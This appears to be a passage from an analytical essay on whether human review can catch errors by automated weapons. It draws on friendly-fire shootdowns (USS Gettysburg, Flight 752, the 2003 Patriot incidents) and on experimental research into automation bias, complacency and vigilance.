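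The time available has varied widely in real shootdowns. The Patriot crew that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute, while the crew of USS Vincennes fired on an Iranian airliner in 1988 about seven minutes after it took off. Extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. Some reviewers of AI-generated target lists have reportedly spent only about 20 seconds on each target, even though no incoming missile forced them to hurry.

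### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles in the Red Sea at US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

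This was an accident during a real attack. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had struck targets of the Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the crew mistook the first jet for another cruise missile. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* notes that crews in the Red Sea have only seconds to decide whether to fire at such a missile.

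The ship's commanding officer decided to engage, so a human was in the loop. But several sources that could have corrected him were unreliable that night. Link 16, the data network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment had been breaking down for weeks, and the people on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The crew had restricted the ship's radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

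A missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, as it is under jamming, but only someone who knew about the fault could have discounted it. Navy investigators blamed distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

The attempt to stop the shooting is a rare case in which the last steps of a review were timed. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the group had taken for an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was following the fight for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches had come about a minute apart. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The five-minute delay was a failure and shouldn't be taken as a normal response time, but it was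 about five times as long as the slower missile in the example above would have allowed.

The Navy released its heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up when a superior seems wrong). The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology but put most of the blame on the commanding officer, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

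That verdict suggests that the shortage of time was only part of the problem. The crew could have learned about the IFF fault days earlier and about the jets' planned return hours earlier. With that knowledge, even a few seconds might have been enough to hold fire, whereas a commander who has to discover the fault during the engagement probably needs minutes.

Part of the fault also lay in software that other ships used. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' automated combat system. No enemy caused these failures, but an enemy who learned of them could have exploited them on several ships.

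### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected a counterstrike. Iran later admitted that the unit had mistaken the airliner for an American missile (WGBH, *Iranian Report Details Chain Of Mistakes In Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane*, 2020).

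By Iran's account, the crew moved their mobile launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1, and forgot to realign it with north, which left its bearings off by 105 degrees. The system therefore showed an aircraft climbing out of the airport to the southeast as coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

According to Janes (2020), the crew tried to report the target to the air-defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but recorded data indicate that the centre never received the message. The centre had already cleared the Ukrainian flight, which gave it independent evidence that the operator lacked, so it might have recognized the aircraft and discovered the alignment error. The operator fired without approval. According to Iran's final report, as summarized in Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the second of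 two missiles exploded 12 seconds after the first and probably did not affect the aircraft.

Three days after the shootdown, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The formula gives about the same time for a very fast missile first seen at the horizon. But the target was a climbing airliner, and nobody on the ground would have been harmed if the operator had waited. He faced a deadline that kept him from checking the target's identity only because he had mistaken it for a missile.

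A Canadian government team examined the case using public and classified information, but had no access to the crash site or witnesses. In its report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Global Affairs Canada, 2021), the team agreed that a misalignment was likely and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. The team knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that he fired without approval, and thought it very unlikely that he had authority to do so.

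Iran and Canada differ over how long the misalignment went uncorrected. Iranian investigators dated it to the unit's move at 04:54, about 80 minutes before the shootdown, and four flights then left the airport safely, according to FlightGlobal. The Canadian team wrote that it went uncorrected for the six hours the unit was deployed. Either way, the earlier departures should also have appeared in the wrong place on the unit's display, and each was a chance to notice the error without a ten-second deadline.

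The Iranian and Canadian reports also disagree about responsibility. According to *Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021), Iran's final report blamed the unit for misidentifying the flight and risk management for failing to protect it. Its analysis of the military, however, concentrated on the operator. The Canadian team held senior officials mainly responsible, who had put air-defence units on high alert beside an open international airport after rating the risk to flights as "low". The Canadian report's chapter *Command and Control Failures* suggests that the operator's message may have failed because the communication system was overloaded or his immediate command was too busy to process it.

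Neither Canada nor Iran was a neutral investigator, which makes their agreement on the misalignment more convincing. Canada lost many citizens and residents in the crash and was seeking reparations, while Iran had first denied responsibility. Neither government blamed enemy deception, although jamming could cut off an operator in the same way.

### Misidentification by pilots

People also misidentify aircraft when no automated weapon proposes the target. A Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, and unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* described the incident as friendly fire. No official findings on the cause appear to be public. Fighter pilots still rely on radar and other electronic aids, so the case can't show how people perform without machines. But it is a reason not to assume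 that a person who identifies the target himself will get it right.

### Whether air defence leaves people a real role

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have left air-defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures in detail, including the Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes and Flight 752. They write that as engineers gave more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. The operator now does little during a normal engagement, but in an abnormal one must understand what the machine has done, judge whether it is wrong and intervene, all as fast as the machine operates.

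Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to abort. The operator has to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around the weapon, and be able to scrutinize the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. Four years later, Gettysburg's crew failed the first two conditions because they didn't know that IFF was broken or that friendly jets were still in the air. Bode and Watts want these conditions written into international law as hard limits on autonomous weapons. They consider strict training necessary but not enough by itself.

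The evidence shows how review can fail, but not how often. It comes from selected cases in which aircraft were lost, and an operator who rejects a false track rarely leaves a public record. The argument about time doesn't depend on such records, because no amount of training will fit a 25-second check into 10 seconds.

Defenders of automation can reply that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, leaves no time for a slower method. If ten 300 m/s missiles cross the horizon together, a single reviewer has 6 seconds for each. At 900 m/s, the reviewer has one second for each. Checking every track properly would let some missiles through and could kill everyone on the ship. The US Army had a similar reason for switching Patriot to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991.

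The reply is convincing for a real saturation attack, and it is a serious problem for Bode and Watts's third condition, because a ship's defences may be unable to meet that condition against the fastest missiles. It doesn't excuse the two shootdowns described here, because the Iranian operator fired at a single aircraft and the Gettysburg fired at jets that were landing after their mission. A rule could allow automatic fire during a saturation attack and require approval the rest of the time, but someone would still have to recognize when such an attack had begun. An enemy could use enough false tracks to trick that person into switching to automatic fire while friendly aircraft were overhead.

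## Automation bias and lapses of attention

A crew with enough time to check a target may still not check it properly. Automation bias can lead people, despite contrary evidence, to follow a machine's wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. People also get worse at noticing rare events as a long, uneventful watch goes on, even without a machine's advice.

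An enemy could exploit both automation bias and lapses of attention. A spoofed signal might make an air-defence system label a returning friendly jet as a missile. An operator who knows the flight schedule but approves the shot anyway makes an error of commission. The enemy might instead get the system to label a real missile as a bird. No alarm sounds, so an operator who attends only to alarms misses the missile, which is an error of omission. Either deception is more likely to work late in a long watch, when the operator is slower to notice anything odd.

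### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment with 80 students. The students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but the researchers programmed it to fail a few times. The gauges were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could catch every failure.

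Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time, despite having the gauges as independent evidence. In weapon review, that would be a catch rate of 35%.

Some of the evidence concerns controllers who can redirect a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight if a more urgent target appears, and who must quickly choose which missile to divert. In a 2004 study that Cummings and colleagues summarize, Cummings found automation bias when a decision aid recommended a single course of action. They also describe a 1994 experiment in which commercial pilots accepted a computer's flight plans that were much worse than the best available. Both studies put people under time pressure, so they can't show how the same people would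 have done without it.

### Why a steady machine gets less attention

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 24 students steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while monitoring an automated system that was supposed to detect engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some students and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Students caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant.

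This inattention to a machine that seems to be working is called complacency. It appeared even when the machine's reliability was constant but low, at about 56%, so it wasn't just a sensible response to a reliable machine. It largely disappeared when monitoring was the students' only task, so they seem to have neglected the automated system because they had other things to do.

Later research supports the main result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for human review of weapons because engineers try to make a weapon's performance as steady as possible. A crew that has watched the system work well for months is therefore working under the condition that produced the most missed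 failures.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments should look less often at one that rarely fails, and will therefore miss some of its failures even with the best possible strategy. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that people look less often than that strategy requires.

This is a good objection to many experiments that count only misses, but reviewers are still just as vulnerable to an enemy. The best way to divide attention depends on how often each instrument fails, which the crew learns from ordinary failures. An operator who sensibly checks the raw radar data for one track in twenty will usually miss a single well-made false track.

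### How a highlighted target draws attention away from others

In a 2001 experiment by Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens, 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display pointed to some of the targets. These cues were always right for part of the experiment and right 75% of the time for the rest.

Cues helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to miss unexpected targets that mattered more. The benefit shrank when the cues became less reliable.

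An enemy could therefore use a cheap decoy as a distraction. The reviewer may recognize the decoy immediately and still miss a real launcher nearby that the software hasn't marked. In the Scud experiment by See and colleagues, people did worse when the cues were wrong, but in Yeh and Wickens's experiment even accurate cues had a drawback.

Supervising too many things at once can also reduce the attention a person gives to each. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which people controlled 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles at once. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16, whether new tasks arrived quickly or slowly. Decoys would add to this workload even if the crew recognized them.

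### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out how long they could watch effectively. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved one small step around a blank dial every second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened a few times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

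This decline is different from the effect of rarity described earlier. People miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even at the start of a search. In Mackworth's test the double steps were equally common throughout, and people still got worse at noticing them. The decline also differs from complacency, which appeared in students who were busy. An air-defence crew can suffer from both in one night, with attention declining over hours of watching a quiet screen and complacency setting in when a raid gives the crew too much to do.

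Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. One explanation is that people become less able to tell a signal from its background. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the evidence for this is unsound, because people in these tests give so few false alarms that a change in their willingness to respond can look like a loss of that ability. If they are right, a tired operator may see an odd detail on the screen but let the error pass because the detail doesn't seem worth reporting.

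No opponent controlled the pointer in Mackworth's experiment. A crew on a real watch might do better than his subjects, because the work is more varied and the stakes keep people alert, or worse, because a watch can last much longer than his two-hour test.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They had 10 seconds for each aircraft, or 7 in some rounds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

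Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People in the middle of the index changed their answer after AI advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those at the bottom and 16% for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

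These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they aren't rates of automation bias. A better measure of judgement is the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, that share rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The task was also hard for the participants, who got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got every practice answer wrong.

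### Military cadets and civilians of the same age

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

Those figures make both groups look more resistant to wrong advice than they were, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

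These rates count only people who gave up a right answer, so they leave out reviewers who would miss the AI's error because they had already made the same mistake. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they already agreed with the wrong advice about 23% of the time and switched to it another 8% of the time. As reviewers, they would then have let through nearly a third of the AI's errors, mostly because they had made the same mistakes unaided. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and hid nothing.

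The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in this task.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias could be effective. The study doesn't establish that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians, because the cadets were all taking a course at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background. AI background did not predict who would follow wrong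 advice, so this smaller study doesn't directly support the earlier finding about knowledge of AI. However, its statistical model wasn't designed to detect a rise followed by a fall.

### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports much higher rates of following wrong advice. In three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers gave 1,372 people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

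In the first experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in the other 7.1% of cases. Shaw and Nave call accepting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender".

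The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each problem. When the chatbot was wrong, people followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Gupta (2026) writes in the Stanford Daily article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that the limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. That matches a figure in the paper, but it is easy to misread.

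The tripling comes from a model of the pooled data that compares following the chatbot with rejecting it and finding the right answer. Judging from the published shares, the rate of following the chatbot rose only from about 76% to 80%, while the rate of correct rejections fell from about 18% to 6%. The ratio roughly tripled because so few people under time pressure could solve the problem themselves. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88 times the odds.

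A weapon's reviewer can stop an error without knowing the right answer, for example by vetoing a false missile track without working out that the object is an airliner. When every rejection counts as a catch, the catch rate in the pooled data fell only from about 24% to 20% under the time limit. For weapon review, the worrying result is that the rate was so low even without a time limit.

In the third experiment, money and feedback together helped people catch the chatbot's errors. Some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group, so they were better at telling good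 advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a reviewer in combat seldom gets such quick feedback.

### When people resist the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They had seen the model make mistakes, and they were less forgiving of those than of a person's. In weapon review, this reaction would lead to false vetoes.

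The West Point study may overstate such resistance. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The rejections were about as numerous as all the easier trials with AI advice, which suggests that many came from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

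The evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. It also cites a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. The 25 airline pilots in that experiment missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to announce. After a false engine-fire message, pilots shut down the engine although its other indicators were normal, and many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. Experts know more about what a real fire looks like, but they have also spent years using equipment that is nearly always right.

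Some studies have found no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2022 that Dutch participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

These results suggest that people may simply defer to advice, whoever gives it. That matters for psychology, but the results are less reassuring for weapon review. A wrong identification gets through when the reviewer accepts it, whether or not the reviewer would have accepted it from a colleague.

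### From students and volunteers to trained crews

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers with little training in the task and little to lose. A weapon crew knows its equipment, may have practised for particular faults, and knows that a mistake can kill people. The cadets' results and the effect of paying for right answers suggest that trained, motivated people would catch more errors.

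The students had other advantages over a crew. In both the aircraft and the chatbot experiments, about half of the AI's advice was wrong, so anyone paying attention had good reason to doubt it, whereas a crew may go years without seeing a serious error. The students in Skitka's experiment could also check the advice against gauges that never failed, but an enemy may have corrupted the other data that a crew would use to check. Working in a team does not reliably solve the problem, since Cummings and colleagues cite research showing that teams are also susceptible to automation bias.

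The rate at which people follow wrong advice ranges from 8% to more than 70%, depending on the people, the task and how the researchers counted, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a weapon. The direction of certain effects carries over better. People miss more of a machine's failures when it has performed consistently and they are busy, and they miss things that an aid would normally have flagged.

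No opponent chose the errors in these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice wrong at random, and Skitka's team scheduled the aid's failures in advance. Shaw and Nave came closest to deception. Their chatbot gave the wrong answer that people already found tempting, much as an enemy would choose a decoy that looks like a real launcher. That may help explain why so many people accepted it, although reasoning problems differ from aircraft pictures in many other ways. The chatbot also didn't adapt to the people it was misleading, whereas an enemy could watch which false tracks a crew accepts and send more like them.

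## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike most participants in the experiments on automation bias, the American Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were trained soldiers who expected enemy missiles. Within eleven days they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. All three were accidents, and no investigator found that an enemy had deceived the radar, the crews or the pilot.

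### Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March, local time, two British Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions) flying straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

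Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's IFF check was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile.

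ZG710 did not answer in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, most likely because its power supply had failed. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the flight. The cockpit may not have shown the failure, in which case the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF.

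Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure that shut down the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. McCarthy (2013) notes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone for identification.

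The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought that having one would have made them more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working and that the battery was under orders to engage only targets identified as hostile. Those orders did not protect ZG710 because it had been wrongly identified as hostile.

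According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The published summary doesn't specify how long they would have had to wait, so the reclassification might have come after the minute was up. If the missile had been real, the crew could have died waiting. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms.

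Other sources give different times. The Cove reports three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds for the decision. The British figure is probably the most reliable, because that inquiry had witness statements and shared information with American investigators, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing.

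US Central Command, which ran the war, also concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules. Its investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders wanted another check before the system fired. Hawley explains in his 2017 paper that they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone readied a launcher. This put a person back in the loop, but that person's command applied to the launchers and not to any particular target.

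On 2 April, the system reported the false ballistic-missile track that Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

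The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys a target by colliding with it. It found a US Navy F/A-18 rather than a ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

Central Command's account differs somewhat. It found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*; NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). The two accounts may be compatible. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that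 happened here, White's jet helped create the false track, and the second battery's report was not independent confirmation of the first.

Investigators also disagreed about whether someone should have stopped the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The board's report is classified, so outsiders can't check what evidence was on the screen. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details. Hawley maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

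### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

About two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi, and fired a missile at the battery. Ding reports no casualties.

The warning was correct, since a radar had locked on, but the pilot misjudged whose radar it was. No automated weapon proposed the target, so the misidentification was the pilot's own. Ding writes that pilots already feared flying in areas covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often.

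The battery's operators were seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real, according to a news report on the experiences of Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery. The report is quoted in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. So at least some crews doubted the machine. Nobody has published how many false tracks they rejected, so we can't use the two shootdowns to calculate what share of errors human review caught.

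### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

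With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate produces a noticeable share of wrong engagements. If the system misreads a fraction $f$ of $N$ friendly sorties as missiles, the crews accept every misreading, and they also engage $M$ real missiles, then

$$\text{share of engagements that are wrong} = \frac{fN}{fN + M}$$

If the system misreads one sortie in 20,000, it will produce about two false targets over 41,000 sorties. With nine real targets, that makes about 18% of engagements wrong. This matches the record of American Patriot units, which engaged friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements. In a war with 200 real missiles and the same number of sorties, the same error rate would make only about 1% of engagements wrong.

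The rate of one in 20,000 is calculated from the shootdowns, so it leaves out false tracks on which nobody fired. It also treats each sortie as one chance for error, although several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation may have been far lower.

Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, but this includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the batteries did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where the system predicted they would land. If these are included, two of the 17 objects the system treated as enemy missiles, or 12%, were friendly.

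The overall figure combines two labels with very different records. Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct. American crews engaged only one supposed anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. One case proves little, but there was also good reason to doubt that label in advance. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraq put almost no planes in the air, according to *Patriot plane postmortem* (2003). The article quotes Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director, as saying that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British.

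Coyle's rule would have helped a crew only if they suspected the object was an aircraft. A crew looking at a missile symbol needed to know how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire. The British inquiry noted that the crew had trained for generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq.

### Competing explanations

Hawley puts most of the blame on misplaced trust and poor preparation. The Army Research Laboratory began its study in 2004 after Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot's software had misclassified tracks in a series of tests before the war, but that operators' training and procedures did not account for this. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them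 more in routines than in judgement. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

He had made much of this argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a position to defend. But the Army's own board agreed that training was inadequate for such a lethal system, and the British inquiry listed the training as a contributory factor.

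The Defense Science Board gave more weight to equipment. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Its other main criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

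The British inquiry listed several causes without singling out a main one. Besides the missile criteria, rules of engagement, IFF and training, they included flight routes planned without regard to the Patriots' likely arcs of fire, and misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF.

Ding traces the problem to the way the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's developers followed a "waterfall" process: they set the requirements first, then designed and built the system, and left most testing by soldiers until the end. By then, it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design, so operators had to compensate for its faults. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, because they would still have had too little time and information to override the system.

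He probably underestimates what training could have done, though he is right that practice could not have given the isolated battery information about the returning Tornados. A crew taught to use the full minute might have seen ZG710's label change. The tactical director on 2 April needed only to know that a ready launcher would fire automatically. Better training could have taught this, or the console could have displayed a warning of an automatic launch before accepting the order.

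### What the Army changed, and what it did not

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since there is often too little time to get approval to engage a ballistic missile. The restriction was not tested during the war, because no more ballistic missiles arrived for Patriot to engage. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

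The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it prevents automatic fire and requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. This fixes the flaw in the standby arrangement, because the operator now approves an attack on a track instead of a change in the launchers' status. But the control gives the operator no new information about whether the track is real.

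The Army also tried to give the people making the firing decision more information. It tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, where a larger team with a wider view of the airspace could make the decision instead of two people in a van. In 2006, it tested the center with software intended to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. According to Hawley's 2007 report, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. The test crews had not met their training goals, so the results don't show how well the center and software would work with a properly trained crew.

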